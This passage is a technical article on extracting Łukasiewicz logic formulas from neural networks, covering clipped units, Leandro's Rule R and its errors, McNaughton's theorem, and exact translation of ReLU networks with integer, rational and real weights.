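Łukasiewicz logic also has a weaker AND, min(x, y), which gives 0.5 when both statements are half true. The two ANDs differ most clearly when a statement is combined with itself. With x = 0.7, min(x, x) is 0.7, but x ⊙ x is 0.4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, logicians typically add a stronger AND because using a partly true assumption twice may lead to a different degree of truth than using it once.

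### One unit for each connective

*The logic of neural networks* (Castro and Trillas, 1998) established an equivalence between multilayer feedforward networks and linear combinations of Łukasiewicz propositions. A clipped unit with weights of −1 or 1 and the right integer bias computes a connective exactly, which makes the result useful for unit-by-unit extraction.

The clipped function σ replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For OR, the sum x + y is never negative, so only the upper limit matters and σ(x + y) = min(1, x + y). For AND, x + y − 1 never exceeds 1, so only the lower limit matters and σ(x + y − 1) = max(0, x + y − 1). NOT is σ(1 − x), and implication is σ(−x + y + 1).

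Carlos Leandro, a mathematician in Lisbon, built an extraction method on this observation. Leandro (2009), in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Logics Using Neural Networks*, lists all the units with two inputs:

| Weight of x | Weight of y | Bias for AND | Formula | Bias for OR | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | x ⊙ y | 0 | x ⊕ y |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | x ⊙ ¬y | 1 | x ⊕ ¬y |
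| −1 | 1 | 0 | ¬x ⊙ y | 1 | ¬x ⊕ y |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | ¬x ⊙ ¬y | 2 | ¬x ⊕ ¬y |

The implication x → y is in the third row, because it equals ¬x ⊕ y. With any other integer bias, the output is constant. For example, σ(x + y − 2) is always 0 and σ(x + y + 1) is always 1. (Leandro writes that a unit with two negative weights is always 1 if its bias exceeds 1. This is a slip, since the bias 2 gives ¬x ⊕ ¬y; the output is constant only from 3 upwards.)

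For inputs of 0 and 1, a clipped unit with an integer bias b and weights of −1 or 1 gives the same output as a threshold unit with θ = 1 − b. The first row of the table therefore contains the textbook AND and OR units, with thresholds of 2 and 1. The formulas also hold for all values between 0 and 1, which is new.

A single unit cannot compute every connective. Between its two cuts, a clipped unit's output changes at a constant rate with each input, but the weaker AND, min(x, y), rises with x only until x reaches y. Computing it takes two units, since min(x, y) = x ⊙ (x → y). With x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, the first unit gives x → y = 0.5 and the second gives 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2.

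The upper cut is also necessary. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) proves that no Łukasiewicz formula expresses the plain sum x + y, which can reach 2, or a ReLU unit on its own.

### Any number of inputs

Leandro's method classifies larger units by their bias. Suppose a clipped unit has m inputs, of which n have weight −1 and p have weight 1, so that m = n + p. Its output is

σ(−x₁ − … − xₙ + xₙ₊₁ + … + xₘ + b).

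- If b = 1 − p, the unit computes the conjunction ¬x₁ ⊙ … ⊙ ¬xₙ ⊙ xₙ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ xₘ.
- If b = n, the unit computes the disjunction ¬x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ ¬xₙ ⊕ xₙ₊₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₘ.

Leandro credits this classification to a work by Dubois and Prade from 2000. The proof has two steps.

1. Write each input with weight −1 in terms of its negation. Since ¬x = 1 − x, we can replace −x by ¬x − 1. The n replacements subtract n in total, so the unit computes σ(L − n + b), where L is the sum of all m literals. With b = n, this is σ(L). With b = 1 − p, it is σ(L − n − p + 1), or σ(L − (m − 1)).
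2. Show that these are the values of the two formulas. An OR of literals adds them one at a time and cuts the total off at 1. Cutting it off after every addition gives the same result as cutting it off once at the end, because a total that has reached 1 can't fall again. The disjunction therefore has the value min(1, L), which is σ(L). An AND adds up the shortfalls in the same way. The m literals fall short of 1 by m − L in total, so the conjunction has the value max(0, 1 − (m − L)), which is σ(L − (m − 1)).

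For example, the unit σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) has two positive weights and the bias −1 = 1 − 2, so it computes x₁ ⊙ ¬x₂ ⊙ x₃. For the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the unit gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. The literals are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, which fall short of 1 by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the formula also gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) derives the same formula for this unit by a different method, which removes one variable at a time.

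The output varies with the inputs only if the bias is in the range from 1 − p to n, which contains m integers. With two inputs, one of these biases gives AND and the other gives OR, so the table above is complete. With three or more inputs, the biases in between give units that are neither conjunctions nor disjunctions.

### XOR with intermediate values

The network for XOR has a version with clipped units. It has two hidden units, h₁ = σ(x − y) and h₂ = σ(y − x), and the output unit σ(h₁ + h₂). Each hidden unit has one positive weight and a bias of 0 = 1 − 1, so both are conjunctions: h₁ = x ⊙ ¬y and h₂ = ¬x ⊙ y. The output unit has no negative weights and a bias of 0, so it computes h₁ ⊕ h₂. Substitution gives

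(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (¬x ⊙ y).

At x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, the network and the formula go through the same values.

| | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | σ(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5 | 0.7 ⊙ 0.8 = 0.5 |
| h₂ | σ(0.2 − 0.7) = 0 | 0.3 ⊙ 0.2 = 0 |
| Output | σ(0.5 + 0) = 0.5 | 0.5 ⊕ 0 = 0.5 |

In general, the output is the distance between x and y. When each input is 0 or 1, this is XOR. Rounding the inputs 0.7 and 0.2 to 1 and 0 would have given "true" and hidden that the network's output is only 0.5.

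The agreement extends beyond these two inputs, because each unit's formula matches the unit for all inputs from 0 to 1. The unit's output lies in the same range, so the next layer's formulas cover every value they receive, and the match holds through any number of layers. With sigmoid units, by contrast, a formula that is correct for inputs of 0 and 1 can fail when it receives a value such as 0.7 from the layer below.

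Leandro's own example is a network with four inputs, three units in the first layer, two in the second and one output unit.

1. The first layer computes x ⊙ y, z and z → w. The unit for z only passes its input on, so that the next layer can use it.
2. The second layer computes (x ⊙ y) → z and passes on z → w.
3. The output unit joins the two with ⊕, which gives ((x ⊙ y) → z) ⊕ (z → w).

This formula is always completely true, although Leandro does not mention it. With truth values of 0 and 1, the first implication holds if z is true and the second holds if z is false. With values in between, the whole formula is completely true if either implication is. Otherwise the two add up to (1 − a + z) + (1 − z + w) = 2 − a + w, where a is the value of x ⊙ y, and this sum is at least 1. The network therefore always outputs 1, which is hard to see from its weights.

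Checking whether a formula is always true can take a very long time. The additional truth values do not make the problem fundamentally harder, since it is co-NP-complete in both ordinary logic and Łukasiewicz logic.

### Reading the formulas

The method applies directly only to networks with suitable weights and biases. Ordinary training seldom produces such values, so extractors must either drive the weights to −1, 0 and 1 or extend the logic to cover rational and real weights.

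Even when a network translates exactly into a formula, readers can't apply every Boolean law to that formula. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) lists the laws of the logic, many of which are familiar from Boolean logic. The order and grouping of statements in an OR or an AND do not matter, ¬¬x equals x, ¬(x ⊕ y) equals ¬x ⊙ ¬y, and x ⊕ ¬x is always true. But x ⊕ x equals x only if x is 0 or 1. Requiring x ⊕ x to equal x for all x would turn the logic back into Boolean logic.

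A reader who simplifies a formula by Boolean rules can therefore change what it means. In ordinary logic, XOR can also be written as "x or y, but not both". Here that becomes (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y), which differs from the formula of the XOR network:

| x | y | (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (¬x ⊙ y) | (x ⊕ y) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

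In the last row, one formula is completely false and the other is completely true. They belong to two different networks that give the same outputs for inputs of 0 and 1.

Long formulas are also easy to misread, because their truth values can be the opposite of what most people would expect. An AND of ten conditions that are each 0.9 true is completely false, because the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1. An OR of ten conditions that are each 0.1 true is completely true.

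This can matter in practice. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, extracted the following formula from a network trained on data about heart patients:

disease = ¬(¬p ⊙ ¬d ⊙ ¬v) ⊙ ¬(r ⊙ ¬v ⊙ ¬a).

Here p is the resting blood pressure, d is a change in the electrocardiogram during exercise, v is the number of narrowed vessels and r is the highest heart rate the patient reached, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. The variable a is 1 if the patient's type of chest pain is recorded as "asymptomatic" and 0 otherwise. Under the formula, the patient is ill unless they have every favorable sign in either of two groups: (1) low blood pressure, little change in the electrocardiogram and few narrowed vessels, or (2) a high heart rate, few narrowed vessels and symptomatic chest pain.

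The table compares a healthy patient from Leandro's test data with an invented one. The last column shows the formula's output after rounding every input to 0 or 1.

| | p | d | v | r | a | First group | Second group | Disease | Disease, inputs rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented patient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |

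None of the invented patient's first three values is high, so a doctor who reads the formula as an ordinary rule would consider the first group complete and the patient healthy. But the network adds the three values, and their sum exceeds 1, which shifts its output towards disease. As Leandro points out, anyone who knows the definition of ⊙ can check this by hand, but they have to do the arithmetic to see it.

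The meaning of a value of 0.73 is also unclear. It is not a probability of disease, and many-valued logic has no standard interpretation of intermediate truth values, so their meaning depends on the application. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, Leandro uses a cutoff of 0.5.

Leandro argues that such formulas are still preferable to decision trees, which test conditions such as whether the scaled blood pressure exceeds 0.6 and so discard all finer differences. A Łukasiewicz formula keeps those differences but still involves some arbitrary choices. Leandro scales each continuous measurement so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so a single patient with unusually high blood pressure would lower the truth value of "high blood pressure" for all the others.

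## Units that are neither a conjunction nor a disjunction: the claim of 2009 and its correction

The unit σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) is neither a conjunction nor a disjunction, because its bias is 0. With these weights, a conjunction would need a bias of −1 and a disjunction a bias of 1. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016; first published in 2009) calls this unit "un-representable" and replaces it with an approximate formula. The unit does have an exact formula in Łukasiewicz logic, but that formula has to use some of the inputs twice, which Leandro's method never tries.

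### Splitting a unit into a chain

Leandro breaks up units with three or more inputs by a rewriting step named Rule R:

1. Choose one input and let a new unit combine all the others.
2. Feed the chosen input and the new unit's output into an outer unit, which then has only two inputs.
3. Divide the bias b between the two units so that their biases add up to b and neither unit is constant.
4. Repeat this with the inner unit until every unit has two inputs, and translate each one into its connective.

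For example, if we choose x₃ and give both units a bias of 0, the inner unit σ(−x₁ + x₂) computes ¬x₁ ⊙ x₂. The outer unit adds x₃ to it, which is an OR, so the result is x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂). Leandro lists this formula and two others. Each of the three disagrees with the original unit on one of the eight combinations of 0 and 1.

| Chosen input | Outer bias | Inner bias | Formula | Wrong at (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Unit | Formula's value |
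|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | −1 | 1 | x₃ ⊙ (¬x₁ ⊕ x₂) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | ¬x₁ ⊙ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Leandro uses disagreement between such formulas to test whether a unit is representable. A unit counts as unrepresentable if Rule R turns it into at least two non-equivalent networks.

The formula in the middle row corrects the one Leandro prints, x₃ ⊙ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂). An inner bias of 1 gives an OR, but the printed formula is the AND of all three literals and would be wrong on three of the eight input combinations.

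The list is also incomplete. Exchanging x₂ and x₃ in the first two rows gives two more formulas, and an outer bias of 1 with an inner bias of −1 gives ¬x₁ ⊕ (x₂ ⊙ x₃). Leandro's original rule excludes this last formula by requiring the outer bias to be no larger than the inner one. The formula is as close to the unit as the others, since it is wrong only at (0, 0, 0).

Leandro (2016), in *Knowledge Extraction and Knowledge Integration Governed by Łukasiewicz Logics*, justifies the split by observing that dividing the bias leaves the total sum unchanged. The output can still change, because the inner unit clips its part of the sum before the outer unit adds the chosen input. At (1, 0, 1), the inner sum is x₂ − x₁ = −1, which the inner unit raises to 0. The outer unit then adds x₃ = 1 and outputs 1 instead of 0.

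In a pure OR or AND, clipping after every step gives the same result as clipping once at the end. But in σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃), a partial sum can fall below 0 and a later input can raise it again, so the result depends on how far below 0 it fell.

### Scoring the approximations

To choose among the formulas, Leandro compares each one with the unit on a truth table whose inputs take a fixed number of evenly spaced values. *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics using Linear Neural Networks* (Leandro, 2018) measures the difference by the mean absolute error. When the inputs take only the values 0 and 1, this error is 1/8 = 0.125 for all three formulas. With more values, it first rises to about 0.130 and then falls to 0.126 in the largest table.

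The formula x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂) is exact when x₁ ≤ x₂. Otherwise it is too high by the smaller of x₃ and x₁ − x₂. Averaged over all inputs between 0 and 1, this error is again exactly 1/8.

Leandro's other papers use exp(−mean error) instead, so that a perfect formula scores 1 and one with an error of 0.125 scores about 0.88. This scale makes poor formulas look better than they are. The mean error cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot fall below about 0.37, even for a formula that gives the opposite answer on every combination of 0 and 1. The papers also convert the same result into a percentage in three different ways, giving accuracies of 12.3 percent, 92 percent and 87.5 percent, the last of which matches seven correct rows out of eight.

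### Units that count

In terms of its literals ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃, the unit is

σ(¬x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1).

If the inputs are 0 or 1, the sum of the three literals is the number of literals that are true, and the output is 1 exactly when at least two are true. The unit computes the majority function of ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃.

In general, a clipped unit with m inputs, n of them with weight −1 and the rest with weight 1, computes σ(L − n + b), where L is the sum of its literals. For inputs of 0 and 1, its output is 1 exactly when L ≥ n − b + 1. The bias therefore sets a number k = n − b + 1, and the unit checks whether at least k of its m literals are true. With weights −1, 1 and 1, the possibilities are:

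| Bias | k | Meaning for inputs of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 or less | always true |
| 1 | 1 | ¬x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ |
| 0 | 2 | at least 2 of {¬x₁, x₂, x₃} |
| −1 | 3 | ¬x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ |
| −2 or less | 4 or more | never true |

Of the m biases that give a non-constant unit, the m − 2 between OR and AND give M-of-N conditions, the kind that Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm looked for in 1993. That is one bias out of three for a unit with three inputs, and eight out of ten for a unit with ten.

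For inputs between 0 and 1, the unit computes a graded version of the same condition. Its output is 0 when the truth values of the literals add up to k − 1 or less, then rises linearly to 1 as the sum reaches k. For example, if k = 2 and ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃ have the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, their sum is 1.5, so the output is 0.5.

Counting the connectives also explains why Rule R gives different results for different input orders. Every chain that the rule produces for "at least k of m" contains k − 1 ANDs and m − k ORs. If k is 1 or m, the chain has only one kind of connective, so the order of the inputs does not matter. For every k in between, it has both kinds, so the order changes the result. The condition treats all literals alike, but a chain gives the outer ones far more influence. In x₁ ⊕ (x₂ ⊙ (x₃ ⊕ …)), x₁ alone decides the result for half of all input combinations, and x₂ decides it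 for another quarter.

Such chains can therefore approximate large units poorly. If a unit computes the majority of 101 literals, a chain that alternates between OR and AND matches it on only about 55 percent of the input combinations, little better than guessing.

Even with five inputs, the scores need checking. Leandro (2018) tests four chains for σ(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − x₅), which checks whether at least four of five literals are true. The best chain, by Leandro's scores, has an error of 0.094, or 3 of the 32 combinations. Two others are given errors of 0.656 and 0.531, but the formulas as printed are wrong on only three and five combinations, which are errors of 0.094 and 0.156. Five mistakes is no better than the plain AND of all five literals, which is wrong only on the five combinations where exactly four literals are true.

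The errors also accumulate across units. Leandro's paper on knowledge integration gives a network with seven inputs and four units, three of which are neither ANDs nor ORs. The chains that replace these three score 0.94, 0.88 and 0.88 on a table with five truth values, but the formula for the whole network scores 0.73. This corresponds to a mean error of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the sum of the three separate errors.

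### Why no read-once formula exists

Rule R uses every input exactly once, so all its formulas are read-once. No choice of chain could have worked, because the majority function of three variables has no read-once formula.

1. Suppose there is a read-once formula made of AND, OR and NOT. Move every NOT inwards until it stands directly before a variable, replacing NOT (A AND B) by (NOT A) OR (NOT B) and NOT (A OR B) by (NOT A) AND (NOT B). The formula is still read-once.
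2. Majority depends on all three variables, so each must appear. The outermost connective has two sides, which share three variables without overlap. One side therefore contains a single variable, and so consists of a single literal.
3. If the outermost connective is AND, making this literal false makes the whole formula false, whatever the other two variables are. If it is OR, making the literal true makes the whole formula true.
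4. Fixing one variable of the majority function never makes it constant. If the variable is 1, what remains is the OR of the other two, and if it is 0, what remains is their AND. This contradicts step 3.

The result extends to "at least k of m" for every k strictly between 1 and m. Suppose such a condition had a read-once formula. Setting k − 2 of the variables to 1 and m − k − 1 others to 0 leaves three variables, and the condition is then true exactly when at least two of them are true. For example, setting two variables to 1 in "at least 4 of 5" leaves "at least 2 of 3". Replacing variables by constants and simplifying never makes another variable appear more often, so the simplified formula would be a read-once formula for the majority of three, which does not exist.

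Negated literals make no difference, since the proof does not depend on the signs. Łukasiewicz connectives do not help either, because a formula that matches the unit for all inputs from 0 to 1 must also match it at 0 and 1, where ⊕, ⊙ and ¬ are the ordinary OR, AND and NOT.

Leandro's restriction to chains is harmless in itself. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* discusses formulas in which every step joins a single literal to the rest, as in Rule R's chains. It cites an earlier result that every threshold function with a read-once formula has one of this form. Therefore, if every chain fails for a unit, that unit has no read-once formula of any shape.

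The paper also identifies all the minimal threshold functions that lack a read-once formula. There is one for each number of inputs n ≥ 3, up to negating and renaming variables. It is true when x₁ and at least one other input are true, or when all the inputs other than x₁ are true. A threshold unit computes this if x₁ has weight n − 2, the other inputs have weight 1 and the threshold is n − 1. With n = 3, all the weights are 1 and the function is the majority of three. With n = 4, the condition is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ ≥ 3. A threshold function lacks a read-once formula exactly when fixing some of its inputs (possibly none) can turn it into one of these minimal functions.

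### McNaughton's theorem

Leandro (2018) concludes from the failure of Rule R that "Castro neural networks have more expressive power than Łukasiewicz logic language". Castro networks consist of clipped units with weights of −1, 0 or 1 and integer biases. The conclusion does not follow, because a formula may use a variable more than once. Leandro's own definition of the weaker AND, min(x, y), is x ⊙ (x → y), which uses x twice.

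Robert McNaughton had settled in 1951 which functions have a formula in Łukasiewicz logic. Let f be a function whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. By McNaughton's theorem, f has a formula if and only if it meets two conditions:

- f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.
- There are finitely many expressions of the form m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ + b, with integers m₁, …, mₙ and b, such that at every point f equals one of them.

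Every formula meets these conditions, because variables do, and NOT, ⊕ and ⊙ only add, subtract and cut off at 0 or 1, which creates no jumps or fractional coefficients. The converse is harder to prove. *A Simple Proof of McNaughton Theorem* (2011) proves it, and Mundici's *A constructive proof of McNaughton's theorem in infinite-valued logic* (1994) also shows how to build the formula.

Every clipped unit with integer weights and an integer bias meets both conditions, because it is continuous and its output at each point is 0, 1 or the weighted sum plus bias. Every such unit, including σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃), therefore has an exact formula. Substitution combines the units' formulas into one, so networks of these units can express only what Łukasiewicz logic can.

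The theorem also shows that some units have no formula. The unit σ(x/2) has none because it outputs 0.5 when x is 1, and every formula gives 0 or 1 when its inputs are 0 or 1. A threshold unit that receives values between 0 and 1 has no formula unless it is constant, because its output jumps and formulas are continuous.

### Removing one input at a time

An identity that removes one input at a time leads to the exact formula. For any number f and any x between 0 and 1,

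σ(f + x) = (σ(f) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(f + 1).

Zhang and Bölcskei use this identity to translate single units. They trace it to Mundici and to Rose and Rosser's *Fragments of many-valued statement calculi* (1958). The proof has four cases, one for each range of f.

| Range of f | σ(f) | σ(f + 1) | Right-hand side | σ(f + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f ≤ −1 | 0 | 0 | x ⊙ 0 = 0 | 0, because f + x ≤ 0 |
| −1 < f ≤ 0 | 0 | f + 1 | x ⊙ (f + 1) = max(0, f + x) | the same, because f + x ≤ 1 |
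| 0 < f < 1 | f | 1 | f ⊕ x = min(1, f + x) | the same, because f + x > 0 |
| f ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 ⊙ 1 = 1 | 1, because f + x ≥ 1 |

In a unit, f is the weighted sum of the remaining inputs plus the bias, so it varies with those inputs. The proof still holds, because at any point f has one value, which falls into one of the four ranges.

The factor σ(f + 1) makes up for the early clipping that makes Rule R fail. σ(f) is 0 for every negative f, so it does not distinguish f = −0.1 from f = −1, whereas σ(f + 1) is 0.9 for the first and 0 for the second. Values of f below −1 do not need to be distinguished, because x is at most 1 and cannot raise the sum above 0.

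For σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃), let x be x₃ and f be x₂ − x₁. The identity gives

σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = (σ(x₂ − x₁) ⊕ x₃) ⊙ σ(x₂ − x₁ + 1).

Both remaining units have two inputs. One is the conjunction x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁ and the other is the disjunction x₂ ⊕ ¬x₁, so the exact formula is

((x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₃) ⊙ (x₂ ⊕ ¬x₁).

The table follows the calculation at two points, one with inputs of 0 and 1 and one with values in between.

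| | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 | x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.3, x₃ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₃ | 1 | 0.6 |
| x₂ ⊕ ¬x₁ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Whole formula | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unit, σ(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | 0 | 0.5 |

Rule R's formula (x₂ ⊙ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₃ is too high at both points. Joining it to x₂ ⊕ ¬x₁ with ⊙ lowers it to the correct value. When x₂ is at least as large as x₁, the added part equals 1, so it changes nothing.

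The familiar DNF of the majority function, (¬x₁ ⊙ x₂) ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊙ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊙ x₃), is correct for inputs of 0 and 1 but not for all values between them. If all three literals have the value 0.6, each AND is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.6, while the unit gives 0.8.

The exact formula uses five literals, and no formula for this unit can use fewer. Suppose two of the three inputs appeared only once each. Their branches would meet at a single connective, either AND or OR. If it is an AND, fix the third input at 1. The majority function then becomes an OR of the other two inputs, which is true for three of their four combinations. But a formula that still depends on both inputs would be an AND of two literals, which is true for only one combination. If the connective is an OR, fixing the third input at 0 gives the same kind of contradiction, because the majority function then becomes an AND. At most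 one input can therefore appear only once, so the formula needs at least 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 literals.

The formula is also a network of four two-input units:

1. u = σ(x₂ − x₁)
2. v = σ(u + x₃)
3. w = σ(x₂ − x₁ + 1)
4. output = σ(v + w − 1)

All the weights are −1 or 1, and the biases are integers. Leandro calls a network unrepresentable if no network of this kind, with at most two inputs per unit, can express it. The unit is therefore representable under Leandro's own definition. Rule R missed this network because x₁ and x₂ each feed two units.

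### How long the exact formulas become

The identity replaces one unit with two smaller ones, so each step can roughly double the length of the formula. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that the resulting formula has at most 2ᴹ − 1 literals, where M is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example, M is 3, so the formula has at most 7 literals.

For units that count, the formula for "at least k of m" has exactly C(m + 1, k) − 1 literals. This gives 5 literals for "at least 2 of 3", 14 for "at least 4 of 5" and 352,715 for "at least 10 of 20". The last number is the same as the one obtained by writing out the statements T(i, j), "at least j of the first i inputs are true". The counts agree because, for inputs of 0 and 1, σ(f) is the statement that at least j of the earlier inputs are true, and σ(f + 1) is the statement that at least j − 1 of them are. The old recursion for T(i, j)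 also remains correct for values between 0 and 1 if ⊕ replaces OR and ⊙ replaces AND.

As before, reusing intermediate results avoids most of the growth. The condition "at least 10 of 20" needs 110 such statements, and each statement needs at most two units with two inputs each. A network of at most 220 of these units therefore computes the condition exactly.

Weights larger than 1 are a separate reason for repeating inputs. In a Łukasiewicz formula, each appearance of a variable can change the output by at most as much as the variable changes. A non-constant unit in which x has weight 2 changes twice as fast as x wherever it is not clipped, so x must appear at least twice. Zhang and Bölcskei give the simplest examples, σ(2x) = x ⊕ x and σ(2x − 1) = x ⊙ x. When x is 0 or 1, both units output x, so this repetition matters only for the values in between.

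Leandro's 2026 paper states McNaughton's theorem but keeps the old procedure. If a unit is neither an AND nor an OR, the algorithm tries every chain that Rule R allows and keeps the one with the highest score. The paper also lists as an open question whether finitely many layers of Łukasiewicz connectives can approximate every function of the kind McNaughton described. The theorem answers this, since a formula with finitely many connectives matches each of these functions exactly.

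A chain for "at least 10 of 20" has 20 literals instead of 352,715, but it misrepresents the unit by giving the outer literals most of the influence. Treating "at least 10 of these 20" as a connective, with the graded meaning for values between 0 and 1, gives a description that is both exact and short. For a unit with three inputs, the five-literal formula is short enough that there is little reason to approximate.

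## Exact formulas for whole ReLU networks, 2024 to 2026

Clipped units have exact formulas, but ReLU units are far more common in practice, and their outputs have no upper limit. With ρ(t) = max(0, t), the unit ρ(3x) outputs 3 when x is 1, and 3 is not a truth value. In 2024, Zhang and Bölcskei published an algorithm for ReLU networks with integer weights and biases whose inputs and final output lie between 0 and 1. Even if units inside the network output more than 1, the algorithm returns one Łukasiewicz formula that matches the network at every point.

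### The three steps

1. Replace each ReLU unit by one or more clipped units.
2. Translate each clipped unit with the identity that removes one input at a time.
3. Substitute the formulas into one another, layer by layer.

The first step relies on the inputs being bounded. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a unit's weighted sum plus bias can't exceed the bias plus all the positive weights. Call this maximum B. If B is at most 1, the upper cut never takes effect, so σ can simply take the place of ρ. If B is larger, the algorithm cuts the output into slices of height 1:

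ρ(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) + …,

with as many terms as it takes to reach B. For example, a ReLU unit that can reach 2.6 becomes three clipped units. At t = 1.7 they output 1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 1.7. The three units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the original, and only their biases differ.

The algorithm has to start at the inputs. Once the first layer consists of clipped units, its outputs also lie between 0 and 1, and the same arithmetic gives the bounds for the second layer. These bounds can be too wide, because they ignore that two units may never be on together. When they are, the algorithm adds clipped units that always output 0, which makes the result longer but not wrong. At the end, it also applies σ to the output unit, which changes nothing because the network's output always lies between 0 and 1.

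A small network shows all three steps. The "hat function" g rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. A network with two ReLU units computes it:

g(x) = ρ(2x) − 2ρ(2x − 1).

The first unit can reach 2, so it becomes σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1). The second can't exceed 1, so it becomes σ(2x − 1). Collecting terms leaves σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1), which is a network with two hidden clipped units and the output unit σ(h₁ − h₂). The translations are h₁ = x ⊕ x, h₂ = x ⊙ x and h₁ ⊙ ¬h₂ for the output. Substitution gives

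(x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x).

| x | x ⊕ x | x ⊙ x | Whole formula | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This formula reduces to "x and not x" in Boolean logic, so it is never true. In Łukasiewicz logic, its truth value rises as x gets closer to one half, where the formula is completely true.

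Logicians already had two procedures for turning a function of this kind into a formula, one from Mundici's 1994 proof of McNaughton's theorem and one from a 1998 thesis by Aguzzoli. Both start from the function's graph and don't use the structure of the network that computes it. Zhang and Bölcskei describe both as limited to functions of one input. Their own algorithm accepts any number of inputs.

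### Division and multiplication by constants

Training rarely produces integer weights, and plain Łukasiewicz logic has no formula even for σ(x/2). The remedy is to add connectives to the language.

Gerla introduced Rational Łukasiewicz logic in 2001. It has an additional operator for each positive whole number i, written δᵢ, which divides a truth value by i. In 2002, Amato, Di Nola and Gerla connected this logic with networks of clipped units that have rational weights. To translate such a unit, let s be the least common multiple of the denominators of its weights and bias, and let f be its weighted sum plus bias. Then

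σ(f) = (1/s) · [σ(sf) + σ(sf − 1) + … + σ(sf − (s − 1))].

Every unit on the right has integer weights and therefore a formula, and δₛ divides each result by s. For the unit σ(x/2 + y/2), which computes the average of x and y, s is 2 and the formula is

δ₂(x ⊕ y) ⊕ δ₂(x ⊙ y),

or half of "x or y" plus half of "x and y". With x = 0.7 and y = 0.6, this gives 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65.

For real weights, Di Nola and Leuştean (2014) developed Riesz MV-algebras, the algebraic side of a logic with an operator Δᵣ for every real number r from 0 to 1, which multiplies a truth value by r. The elimination identity then works with a fraction of an input as well as a whole one. For any m between 0 and 1,

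σ(f + mx) = (σ(f) ⊕ Δₘx) ⊙ σ(f + 1).

Zhang and Bölcskei apply it to the unit σ(x₁/√2 − 2x₂). Removing x₁ in one go, with m = 1/√2, gives

(σ(−2x₂) ⊕ Δₘx₁) ⊙ σ(1 − 2x₂).

The first term, σ(−2x₂), is always 0, and σ(1 − 2x₂) is the negation of σ(2x₂) = x₂ ⊕ x₂. The formula is therefore Δₘx₁ ⊙ ¬(x₂ ⊕ x₂). In words, it is "about 71 percent of x₁, and not (x₂ counted twice)." With x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2, the unit gives 0.636 − 0.4 = 0.236, and the formula gives 0.636 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.236.

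Computers store every weight as a rational number, so the division operators are in principle enough for any trained network, as Zhang and Bölcskei noted in 2026. The resulting formulas can be absurdly long, though. Take a unit with unremarkable weights, σ(0.37x − 0.82y + 0.15). Here s is 100, so the rational method produces 100 clipped units with weights 37 and −82. The absolute values of these weights add up to 119, so the bound on the length of each formula is 2¹¹⁹ − 1 variable occurrences, or about 7 · 10³⁵. Multiplication by constants gives a formula with three:

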